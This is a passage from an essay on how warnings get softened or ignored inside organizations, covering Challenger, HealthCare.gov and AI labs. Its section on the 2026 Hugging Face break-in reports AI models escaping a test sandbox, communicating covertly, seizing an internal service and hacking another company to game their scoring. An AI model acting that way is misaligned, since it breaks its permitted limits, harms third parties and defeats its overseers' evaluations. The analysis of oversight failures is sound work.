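The manager can therefore say that readiness is "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and the boss will believe it is 0.15 or 0.65, respectively. A manager who sees a readiness of 0.2 wants the boss to believe 0.3. Saying "below" makes the boss's belief 0.15 too low for the manager, while saying "above" would make it 0.35 too high, so the manager admits that the model isn't ready. At this bias, no more detailed set of reports would be credible.

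With a bias of *b*, the cutoff between two reports is 0.5 − 2*b*, which falls to zero when the bias is 0.25. At that bias or higher, the manager would want to say "above" whatever the truth was, so the boss learns nothing from the report. With a bias of 0.01, the manager could credibly distinguish up to seven levels of readiness.

The boss in this model knows the manager's bias and corrects for it, so the boss isn't too optimistic on average but does lose detail. With no report, the boss's typical error (the root mean square) would be 0.29, and the two-part report reduces it only to 0.18. Many companies report status as a red, yellow or green light, and if their managers are biased, executives might not learn much more from a more detailed scale.

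Crawford and Sobel's result depends on the boss having no way to check the report. If the manager has to attach test results that someone else can rerun, an exact figure can become credible. The result also depends on the boss knowing how biased the manager is. A boss who underestimates the bias will be too optimistic, and one who overestimates it will be too pessimistic.

### When the executive doesn't listen

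Decision-makers sometimes receive bad news and fail to act on it, which researchers call the deaf effect. Keil and Robey described it after interviewing auditors who checked on companies' software projects. Keil and colleagues count that work among the earliest evidence of misreporting on such projects.

Some of these auditors had kept quiet, although finding problems was their job. One thought that telling an executive vice-president to cancel a favorite project would be "career suicide". Others spoke up without effect. One company promised an auditor a task force that never seriously pursued the problem. Another auditor wrote report after report, until managers told the auditor over lunch that they wouldn't need any more help.

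Many of the warnings led managers to regain control of a project, cut its resources or stop it. In one case, outside auditors got changes by telling the finance and technology chiefs that they would otherwise walk out. Staff auditors took a bigger personal risk because they depended on the company for their jobs.

These are the auditors' own accounts, and people rarely think managers were right to reject their advice. One account is especially useful because it explains the managers' response without making them look foolish. The auditor suspected that they didn't believe the problem was serious because the project manager and the head of information systems were telling them something different. The mum effect can therefore cause the deaf effect, because an accurate report looks like an exaggeration when other people have softened theirs.

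Michael Cuellar, who had studied the deaf effect with Keil and Johnson, examined its causes in his 2009 doctoral dissertation, *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting*. Decision-makers tended to see the bad news as irrelevant, so they ignored or overruled it and carried on. The effect was also more common when they overestimated their power to affect the outcome (an illusion of control) or saw their surroundings as highly political. The official role of the person reporting the news mattered too. In a political company, an executive may hear a warning as one more move in an argument between departments. Executives at an AI lab could easily treat an engineer's warning this way if she has opposed previous launches, even when she is right about the next one.

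The warning may even be in writing. *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a written warning made months before HealthCare.gov's disastrous launch in 2013. Executives who ignore such warnings also risk hearing fewer of them, because employees learn that speaking up is pointless. In one of Park's experiments, participants read about different companies. They were more likely to perceive a climate of silence when managers rejected criticism and never asked for it, and this made them less willing to report a troubled project.

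Keil and Robey distinguish "cover-up" organizations, where staff hide problems from managers who want to know about them, from "ostrich" organizations, where staff report problems and managers ignore them. If a confident public statement turns out to be false, the executives at an ostrich organization are more to blame, because they had heard the evidence against it.

### When a manager is right to discount a warning

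A manager who acted on every warning would never release anything, and some warnings deserve little weight. Snow and his coauthors estimate that about a fifth of status reports on risky projects make things look worse than they are. Crawford and Sobel's model also applies to pessimists. An engineer who wants her boss to believe that the AI model is 0.1 less ready than it is can credibly say only that its readiness is "below 0.7" or "above 0.7". Her exact figures are no more believable than an over-optimistic manager's.

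It can be perfectly reasonable to think that a particular warning is probably wrong. Suppose that one model in ten has a serious problem. Engineers warn about 80% of the models that have one, but also about 20% of the models that don't. The chance that a warning is correct is then:

*(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.31*

The manager can have good reason to delay the launch even if the engineer is probably mistaken. More than two thirds of the warnings are false alarms, but the chance of a serious problem is still 31% after a warning, up from 10%. If releasing a model with the problem would do ten times as much harm as an unnecessary delay, and a delay would let the team fix it, then delaying is worthwhile whenever the chance of a problem is above 10%.

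A discount that is sensible on its own also becomes unreasonable when several people apply it to the same warning. Suppose engineers at a lab exaggerate risks by a quarter, reporting a true risk of 40% as 50%. Taking a fifth off would correct this exactly. But if the team lead, the manager, the director and the vice-president all take off a fifth, each thinking that no one else has, the chief executive hears about 20%, half the true figure. To avoid the error, they would have to pass on the engineer's original number along with their own opinion of it.

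A manager who discounts a warning for good reasons should be able to explain them. The engineer may have wrongly predicted disaster before the last three launches, or a second team may have run the same test and found nothing. Saying that she is always negative is much less convincing, especially if nobody has checked how her earlier warnings turned out. A manager who is skeptical of gloomy reports should be at least as skeptical of cheerful ones, which seem to be wrong about twice as often on risky projects.

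## What postmortems found about warnings inside organizations

Most research on reporting bad news relies on hypothetical projects or on people's accounts of what they reported. After a disaster, investigators can sometimes use documents and testimony to trace a real warning from one person to the next.

### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked past one of the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints between segments of its booster rockets. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, chaired by William Rogers, reconstructed the preceding day almost hour by hour.

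NASA certified each launch in steps. Contractors vouched for their own parts in writing, and project managers at NASA's centers reviewed those statements. The project managers reported to the program manager, Arnold Aldrich, who reported to the head of space flight, Jesse Moore. Since 1982, NASA had classed the O-rings as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after damage on an earlier flight, the booster project manager, Lawrence Mulloy, placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it six times in a row. Neither Aldrich nor Moore knew about the constraint or the waivers.

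The official readiness claim was therefore incomplete before anyone had seen a forecast of cold weather. Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, signed its certificate on January 9 without mentioning the O-rings. They didn't appear anywhere else in the several inches of paperwork for this launch either. On January 23 Moore announced that the flight was ready, subject to some remaining work.

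On the afternoon of January 27, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature at the Florida launch site would fall to around 20°F overnight. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, and that flight had the worst leak. The engineers told Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative in Florida, who told NASA. On the first conference call, at 5:45 p.m., NASA manager Judson Lovingood heard Thiokol recommend a delay and thought Aldrich should know. His boss, Stanley Reinartz, heard only some questions that needed looking into, and he didn't tell Aldrich.

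On a second call that evening, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended not launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was "appalled", though he added that he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy challenged the reasoning. He later acknowledged that he might have said a 53°F limit could delay launches until April.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice-president then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without the engineers, and at about 11 p.m. Thiokol recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, and nobody spoke.

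After that, Mulloy and Reinartz passed on little of the warning. At about 11:30 p.m. they called Aldrich to say that rough seas might stop ships from recovering the boosters, but they didn't mention the O-rings. At 5 a.m. they told the director of their center that Thiokol had been concerned about the cold and that the discussion had settled the matter. Rogers later asked four top officials, including Aldrich and Moore, whether they had known about Thiokol's objections, and all four said no.

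Lund said he changed his mind because the burden of proof had switched. Thiokol normally had to prove to NASA that its boosters were ready, but that night its staff found themselves trying to prove that they would fail. Boisjoly couldn't, because the evidence was mixed (an O-ring had also leaked on a flight at 75°F) and he had been trying since October to get better test data. At the hearings, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that proof was impossible. Anyone who had proved that all the seals would fail would have been wrong, because five of them held. Engineers at an AI lab would be in much the same position if they had to prove that a model was dangerous before anyone would delay it.

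The commission concluded that the people who made the final decision didn't know about the recent O-ring problems or the engineers' continuing opposition. It found that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at NASA's urging, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. It also criticized managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, where Mulloy and Reinartz worked, for trying to solve serious problems internally instead of reporting them upwards.

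### One in 100, or one in 100,000

NASA's engineers and managers disagreed about the shuttle's overall risk, not only about whether to launch on one cold night. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman's appendix to the commission's report, gives their estimates of the probability of losing a shuttle and its crew on a flight. Working engineers put it at around 1 in 100, and management put it at 1 in 100,000. Management's figure would mean that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

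The range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had estimated the risk from the record of earlier solid-fuel rockets, a method now called reference-class forecasting. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design, and that great care might bring the rate slightly below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no people. Because the shuttle did, they wrote, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". They seem to have confused a target with an estimate, and Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

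Engineers didn't all agree either. Feynman collected these estimates of the chance that the shuttle's main engines would cause a failure:

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| NASA engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Rocketdyne's engineers were 33 times as optimistic as Marshall's, while management was only ten times as optimistic as Rocketdyne's engineers. A reporter who interviewed only the people at Rocketdyne who built the engine would have found a much smaller gap between engineers and managers.

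The shuttle's record couldn't justify management's confidence. It had flown 24 times without a loss before Challenger's last flight, and the chance of such a run is high under either estimate:

*if the risk is 1 in 100: 0.99²⁴ ≈ 0.79*

*if the risk is 1 in 100,000: 0.99999²⁴ ≈ 0.9998*

Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely should still have given the engineers' figure a 44% chance after all 24 successes. The shuttle eventually flew 135 missions and lost two. That rate, about 1 in 68, was far closer to the engineers' figure, even though NASA redesigned the boosters after the first loss.

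Feynman offered two explanations for management's number. NASA might have exaggerated to keep its government funding, or its managers might have sincerely believed the figure, which would mean they hardly communicated with their own engineers. He didn't claim to know which explanation was true.

He also described how people could talk themselves into sincere confidence. On one flight, hot gas eroded an O-ring to a third of the depth at which tests showed it would fail, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load. The designers didn't mean the beam to crack at all, so the bridge has no safety factor, even if it is still standing.

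### Did anyone break the rules?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan started studying the Challenger accident because it looked like a clear case of misconduct. In an interview in *Risk in the rules* (Davies, 1996), she said that halfway through her first year of research she realized she had made "a tremendous mistake". Actions she had taken for violations fully complied with NASA's rules, and she thought the commission had made the same error. In her account, engineers and managers had together come to see the damaged O-rings as an acceptable risk. She called this the normalization of deviance, in which people inside an organization come to see something as normal that outsiders would find alarming.

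Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that engineers couldn't observe the O-rings during a flight, so they inspected them afterwards and made repairs, including with a heat-resistant putty. The shuttle kept coming back, so the repairs seemed to work.

Parts of the testimony support Vaughan. Mulloy told Aldrich about the rough seas because the written launch criteria covered weather in the recovery area. The criteria set no limit on joint temperature, so he considered the O-rings a matter for his own level. The commission also found that NASA had no system requiring every level of management to consider launch constraints and waivers. Even Boisjoly had accepted flying with known O-ring damage in ordinary weather, and he explained his "comfort basis" for this to the commission.

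Her account doesn't excuse everyone. The rules allowed managers to keep quiet but didn't require them to. Lovingood worked under the same rules as Reinartz and still thought Aldrich should hear about the call. In a chapter on the history of the joint, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA had minimized the problem in management briefings as it grew worse. The commission's view that managers knew or should have known of the danger has dominated discussion of the accident, according to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of Marshall.

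If Vaughan is right, an AI lab could follow every step of its safety framework and still publish a readiness claim that its managers believe but that is badly wrong. An auditor who checked only whether the lab had followed its procedures would find no problem. Interviewing the staff might not reveal much either, because they may have become used to the same risks.

### HealthCare.gov

Unlike NASA's top officials, the officials responsible for HealthCare.gov could not say that nobody had warned them. The site, which the American government built for people to buy health insurance, suffered outages and errors as soon as it opened on October 1, 2013. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), an agency of the health department, was in charge of building it.

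McKinsey consultants warned the government about HealthCare.gov six months before its launch. They had reviewed more than 200 documents and interviewed staff, according to Fox News' *Report confirms Sebelius knew of ObamaCare website troubles*. Time reported that they criticized the "insufficient time and scope of end-to-end testing" and a heavy dependence on outside contractors. McKinsey gave four briefings. Health Secretary Kathleen Sebelius, CMS head Marilyn Tavenner and the White House's chief technology officer attended the one on April 4, according to California Healthline's *Report Outlined HealthCare.gov’s Flaws Earlier This Year*. Another took place at the White House on April 8, and President Obama's spokesman later acknowledged that the president had heard about the findings at the time.

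A second warning came less than four weeks before the launch. The House Oversight Committee's *ObamaCare Contractor Warned HHS in September of HealthCare.gov Problems* (2013) quotes a monthly report that CGI Federal, one of the main contractors, sent to CMS on September 6. CGI wrote that, because of the compressed schedule, there was "not enough time built in" for adequate performance testing.

Officials were more optimistic in public. The Christian Science Monitor's *HealthCare.gov* quotes Tim Murphy, who chaired a House oversight panel, as saying that Sebelius, Tavenner and CMS official Gary Cohen had given assurances that "all was well" and that the launch was "on track". After the McKinsey report became public, CMS argued that it had taken appropriate steps to address the problems, according to AJMC's *Report Revealed Warnings for Healthcare.Gov*.

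None of this proves that the assurances were lies. Murphy was a Republican attacking a Democratic president's law, and he chose which words to quote. Officials who were warned in April about what might go wrong could still have been sincerely optimistic by September if they believed their staff had fixed the problems. CGI's warning is harder to reconcile with sincere optimism because it came so late. But it was an item in a routine monthly report to CMS, which doesn't show that Sebelius, Tavenner or Cohen had read it.

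The most thorough investigation was by the health department's own watchdog, the HHS Office of Inspector General (2017), which interviewed 86 people and searched about 2.5 million documents. It found that several groups had raised concerns, but that people either didn't fully pass them on (the mum effect) or didn't act on them (the deaf effect). CMS stayed optimistic and never seriously considered a delay. The investigators thought the most serious failing was the lack of a clear leader, which left CMS unable to see how large its problems had become.

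They also found that an earlier success had probably misled people. In 2010 a small team had built a simpler HealthCare.gov in three months for about $17 million, and it worked smoothly. Staff later said this may have made them underestimate the full website. The first site only let people browse insurance plans, but the second had to check their identities, work out their subsidies and enroll them. The amount of work was also uncertain, because leaders didn't know how many states would use the federal system until early 2013. They had expected as few as eight.

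People may have treated the deadline as more rigid than it was. The law required working insurance marketplaces by January 1, 2014, but let the health secretary set when enrollment would open. CMS and its contractors had the site working for most users within two months of the launch, which suggests that a fairly short delay could have prevented much of the trouble. But the public failure may have brought in the outside experts and made the agency change how it worked. For the following year's enrollment, CMS postponed features that weren't ready.

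### OpenAI and the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of what is publicly known about who noticed the early signs comes from the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26. Its account of what staff saw can be arranged by date:

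| Date in 2026 | What staff at OpenAI noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw a model using an unapproved message board and going online without permission | OpenAI doesn't say |
| June 27 | An alert led responders to suspicious activity coming from a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| July 5–6 | After an outage, responders found that models had taken control of an internal service | They rebuilt the service and restricted access to it, and hacking tests resumed on July 7 |
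| July 17 | Staff had learned that Hugging Face had announced a break-in | They asked, as a customer, whether it affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19–20 | A new alert led to evidence that OpenAI's own models might be responsible | They told Hugging Face and began shutting down the tests |

The break-in began on July 11, two weeks after the on-call staff let the test continue, and ended on July 13. OpenAI connected it to its own models nine days after it began and about eight weeks after the team's observation in May. OpenAI's July 19 alert concerned its own internal systems, and its staff made the connection by comparing evidence with Hugging Face, which had already detected and announced the intrusion.

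The May observation never reached the leaders handling the July 5 incident, or at least they didn't grasp it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they didn't know about the message board or see why it mattered that models were communicating. OpenAI doesn't say whether the team told anyone. The team may have kept quiet, a manager may have dismissed its concerns, or nobody may have known whom to tell. Each of these problems would need a different remedy.

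The June 27 decision was a different kind of failure, because the staff on call had seen the evidence and judged that it wasn't serious enough. Their judgment may have been understandable, since a test of hacking ability normally produces suspicious activity, and a real escape could easily look like more of it. This resembles what Vaughan described at NASA, although OpenAI hasn't published the staff's reasons.

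OpenAI's public account became fuller over time. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement on July 21 and promised a thorough review, overseen by its board's safety committee, and a technical report within weeks. Emily Forlini's *Fortune* article *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) noted that by late July Hugging Face had published a 23-page account, while OpenAI had offered seven bullet points. In the August report, OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) was blunter, saying the company had missed and failed to act on several warning signs.

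OpenAI's technical report described the incident as an outlier caused by a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", while the accompanying blog post, published the same day, called it a "warning shot" for OpenAI and the world. The report gives some reason to prefer the second description, since OpenAI found that cheating and probing for weaknesses had increased during the training that led to the main model involved.

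Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that the August report didn't include the instructions the models had received, any code, or examples of the messages they left for one another. OpenAI did quote several of those messages in its blog post.

The missing information about people matters more for judging how OpenAI handles warnings. OpenAI doesn't identify the team that saw the activity in May or say who made the decision on June 27. Both events appear in the report's main text but not in its table of key events or the blog post's 16-entry timeline. Those lists cover the models' actions in detail, and the report's table gives times to the minute. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its staff detected and responded to the early signs.

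Outside investigators couldn't fill this gap. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, for an independent analysis, but only of July 7 to July 13, according to Forlini. That period starts on the day the hacking tests resumed, so it excludes the May observation, the June alert and the July 5 response. It also ends before OpenAI discovered the break-in. The investigators were studying how the models behaved, and within those limits they had good access. METR thanked OpenAI for about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' private reasoning, and for arranging conversations with staff. It called this "an excellent precedent".

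METR and Redwood's findings show why outside access is worth having. They found that the models attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scoring system. The usual explanation was that the models broke in to steal the answers to their test, but they had worked out how to produce answers within hours of finding one another. No outsider has published a comparable check on OpenAI's account of its own staff. The Rogers Commission, by contrast, questioned named managers in public about what they had said to whom, and the inspector general interviewed people from the health secretary down to contractors.

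### Hindsight and the launches nobody investigates

Warnings look clearer once people know the outcome than they did at the time. Vaughan told Davies that she put off interviewing NASA staff because hindsight would distort their memories. She first spent years reading documents from before the accident.

The commission's most important claim was that a launch would have been "highly unlikely" if the decision-makers had known all the facts. The launch director testified that he wouldn't have launched, and the director of Marshall said that he would have objected. But their testimony is open to doubt, because seven people had died and hardly any official would have told a public hearing that he would have gone ahead anyway. Mulloy and Reinartz had heard the engineers' case that night, and it hadn't persuaded them.

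Investigators also know which warning to look for. The night before the launch, McDonald gave NASA three reasons to delay: the O-rings, the ice on the launch pad and the rough seas. After the accident, only the O-rings seemed to matter. Mulloy testified that managers at his level dealt with many problems they never reported to Aldrich. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the alerts its responders handled in June turned out to be harmless. Without that number, it is hard to know whether letting the test continue on June 27 was careless or an ordinary judgment that happened to be wrong.

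Hindsight can also make a remedy look better than it is. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also says it improved its monitoring during the investigation to catch the kinds of behavior involved. If the current system includes those improvements, its success on this incident is weak evidence that it would catch a different one.

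Another problem is that hardly anyone investigates projects that succeeded. Suppose 20 of a company's 1,000 launches failed, and engineers had warned against 18 of those 20 but also against 282 of the launches that went well.

*failures that followed a warning: 18 ÷ 20 = 90%*

*warnings that came before a failure: 18 ÷ 300 = 6%*

Of the launches that engineers warned against, 94% went well. The warnings were still valuable, because only 2 of the 700 launches without one failed, or about 0.3%. Neither figure can be worked out from the 20 postmortems alone. Nearly all of them describe ignored warnings, so someone who read nothing else might conclude that ignoring a warning usually leads to disaster.

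NASA's record includes some cases in which a manager set a warning aside and no accident followed. Mulloy waived the O-ring constraint for six flights before Challenger's last one, and all six returned safely. At the time, each safe return looked like evidence that the waiver had been reasonable. One well-documented accident can show how a warning can get lost between an engineer and an executive, but not how often that happens or how often the executive was right to go ahead.

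Feynman partly avoided this problem by examining parts of the shuttle that hadn't failed. The main engines had worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, yet he found that NASA had gradually relaxed its standards for them, much as it had for the boosters. By contrast, he thought the work on the computer software was of the highest quality. A separate group tested the software as a skeptical customer would, and everyone treated an error found at that stage as very serious. But managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests, because they seemed unnecessary so late in the shuttle's history.

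## What AI lab insiders have disclosed and how much it proves

Most of what the public knows about private opinion at AI labs comes from employees who chose to speak, usually after leaving or on condition of anonymity. By contrast, the Rogers Commission could call NASA's engineers to a hearing and ask what they had told their managers. The employees who spoke may be typical of their colleagues or very unusual, and it's hard to tell which without knowing what stops the others from talking.

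### What keeps insiders quiet

In the best-known case, the obstacle was money. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticize the company. Under OpenAI's exit terms, departing employees who didn't sign could lose their vested equity (stock they had already earned). The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which helps insiders raise concerns, reports that Kokotajlo risked about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth. It also cites a post on the forum LessWrong that put the number of former employees bound by such terms at more than 500.

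OpenAI backed down after the terms became public in May 2024. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed by the clause and hadn't known about it. OpenAI then told former employees that it was releasing them from their promise not to criticize the company, unless the promise had been mutual. AIWI notes that only five people have publicly confirmed their release, but this is weak evidence of how many were released, because people who don't want to criticize OpenAI have no reason to announce that they can.

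Kokotajlo's disclosure was unusually strong evidence because it concerned a document, so people could see what the agreement prohibited without relying on his memory or judgment. It also made the earlier silence of former OpenAI employees weaker evidence that they were content, since they had faced the same penalty for criticizing the company whether or not they were worried.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and to create an anonymous way for staff to reach the board, regulators and independent experts. They also wanted protection for employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. Six of the 13 signed anonymously.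 Some signers feared "various forms of retaliation", according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Openai safety open letter whistleblower agi*, a copy of an article from The Verge. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, welcomed debate and already had an anonymous hotline.

When a lab drops non-disparagement terms, ordinary confidentiality terms still apply. An engineer may be free to call her former employer reckless but not to say which test a model failed. Her public statement will then be vague, whether or not she knows of a specific problem.

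Staff who talk to outsiders may also get caught. AIWI reports that in February 2026 OpenAI's security team was using a special version of ChatGPT to compare news stories based on leaks with internal messages, email and documents, and identify employees who had had access to the leaked information. On October 1 the company said it had parted ways with three researchers who had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that all three worked on safety and had allegedly given the information to an outside AI safety organization.

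OpenAI didn't say publicly what the information was. Joshua Achiam, who had left as the company's chief futurist in July, argued that this mattered a great deal. He didn't think safety researchers should be free to reveal any technical secret they liked, but he wanted to know what kind of information could justify such a damaging step. Details of how to train a model would be a legitimate secret, which is quite different from evidence that a published safety claim was wrong. Colleagues who don't know which it was may avoid talking to outsiders about anything.

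Some people also stay quiet out of loyalty, or because they think they can do more good from inside. After several departures in 2024, Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, wrote that OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world for a researcher who took AI risk seriously. Researchers there could study the most advanced systems and would be well placed to raise the alarm about a dangerous one. If so, a worried researcher who leaves has probably lost confidence that staying will help, and one who stays may be just as worried but more hopeful about changing the company.

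### What the law protects

American whistleblower laws have mainly protected people who report lawbreaking, so they do little for someone worried about a danger that no law addresses. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further by barring companies that develop the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or from using a contract to stop them. "Catastrophic" means, roughly, that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, but not proof. AIWI calls SB 53 the first US state law with protections for AI whistleblowers.

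SB 53 also protects employees who report violations of the law itself, including its ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The largest developers must give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send them monthly updates on what the company is doing about each report.

These protections are fairly narrow. They cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so they may not cover an engineer who only trains models. Covered employees can report to California's attorney general, to federal authorities or to people inside the company with the power to act. SB 53 doesn't protect someone who talks to a journalist, posts on social media or sends a file to a nonprofit. If the three researchers OpenAI dismissed did share information with an outside safety group, SB 53 would probably not have protected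 that disclosure.

Whistleblower protection can cover warnings about danger but probably doesn't cover most warnings about schedules. An engineer who expects a security upgrade to be six months late hasn't necessarily seen a catastrophic danger or a false statement, especially if the company called the date a goal. The ban on misleading statements also exempts those made reasonably and in good faith, so an executive who signs an over-optimistic risk report because managers softened the bad news may have broken no rule. Members of Congress have proposed a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

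### A week to test GPT-4o

Some insiders have described how OpenAI tested particular models, which bears directly on its readiness claims. In July 2024, employees told The Washington Post that the company had squeezed safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date, and had sent out invitations to a launch party before the testers knew whether the model was safe. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. The quotation also appears in *Openai safety concerns agi*, a copy of another Verge article on techyes.pages.dev.

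OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners on safety, though it accepted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. It didn't deny that the schedule was tight, so the two sides disagreed less than the headlines suggested. The employees inferred from the short schedule and an early party invitation that the process had failed, while the company inferred that it had held up. Neither account shows whether the tests missed a dangerous ability. The episode does show that the launch date was fixed and the testing had to fit in before it.

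AIWI's case collection includes a similar account of later models, which the Financial Times published in April 2025. According to the article, OpenAI had cut safety testing of its leading models from months to days. Testers of an earlier model, GPT-4, had six months and found some dangerous capabilities only after two. Insiders also said that OpenAI had run tests on earlier versions of its models than the ones it released. OpenAI answered that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and that the versions it tested were essentially the same as the final ones.

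The insiders' strongest point is the discovery two months into GPT-4's testing. To get as far in a week, testers would have to work almost nine times as fast:

*61 days ÷ 7 days ≈ 8.7*

Shorter tests could be as good as longer ones, since automated systems now do some kinds of safety testing many times faster than people. A tester who says the time fell from months to days knows only that the schedule got shorter, and the claim that the tests got worse is an inference from that. OpenAI could answer the criticism with fairly little effort by running its short tests on the old version of GPT-4 and publishing how many of the model's known dangerous capabilities the tests found.

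### The man who led the launch reports

David Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports that in three and a half years there, he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of leading models. He resigned in October 2026 and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

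Much of what Robinson says he saw concerns how people worked. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him saying that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting that we seldom had the chance to consider big changes". He never met a colleague who had experience keeping aircraft, nuclear reactors or the financial system safe. This testimony is useful, but OpenAI is a large company and he can't have met everyone.

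From this he concludes that OpenAI is "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He also argues that OpenAI's practice of releasing a model, finding problems and then improving the safeguards "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures will get bigger as the models become more capable. As evidence he cites the Hugging Face break-in and other cases in which OpenAI's models acted without permission.

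OpenAI calls this practice iterative deployment and usually defends it by saying that releasing weaker models reveals problems while they are still small. Robinson could accept that and still be right that the practice has to end at some point. He and OpenAI disagree about whether a failure could soon be too big to recover from. Robinson cites Paul Christiano in support, a safety researcher who had joined OpenAI's board a few weeks earlier and had written that rapid progress carried a real risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future. On this point, at least, the worry Robinson describes was already public and came from someone who oversees the company.

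None of the passages these news reports quote from Robinson's essay accuses OpenAI of publishing a false safety report, though he was better placed than almost anyone to know of one. He may not have known of any, or his confidentiality terms may have kept him from disclosing it. The quoted passages are a strong reason to think that OpenAI's safety staff were overstretched, but a much weaker reason to doubt any particular finding in the 12 reports.

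OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". He listed improvements in security, training, outside testing and monitoring. Constantin reports that OpenAI had held back a model that same week, shelving the launch of Astra because it failed the company's own safety tests. Pusateri's reply didn't address Robinson's remarks about the pace of work or the lack of people from other safety-critical industries.

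### Coxon, and two colleagues who stayed

A month before Robinson's essay, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote on social media that "neither company is acting responsibly". According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), Coxon wrote that OpenAI staff hadn't absorbed what was at stake for civilization, while Anthropic staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

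Coxon knew firsthand how colleagues at both companies talked about risk. But his forecast that AI systems will soon be able to "hack anything" and gain real power is an inference that people outside the labs can also make from public evidence. He didn't describe a failed test or a misleading risk report, and his job was training models rather than judging whether they were ready.

Neither company replied immediately to Huamani's request for comment. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". According to Nolan, executives at both companies have argued that safety and capability don't inherently conflict, because more powerful models also seem better at doing what users intend most of the time. They accept that the consequences can be more severe when such a model goes wrong.

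Two of Coxon's colleagues who still worked at Anthropic then confirmed part of what he had written. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He also said Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads a team called Cognitive Oversight, stressed that he was speaking for himself. He wrote that researchers had no reliable way to align these systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards ...". He thought companies carried on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

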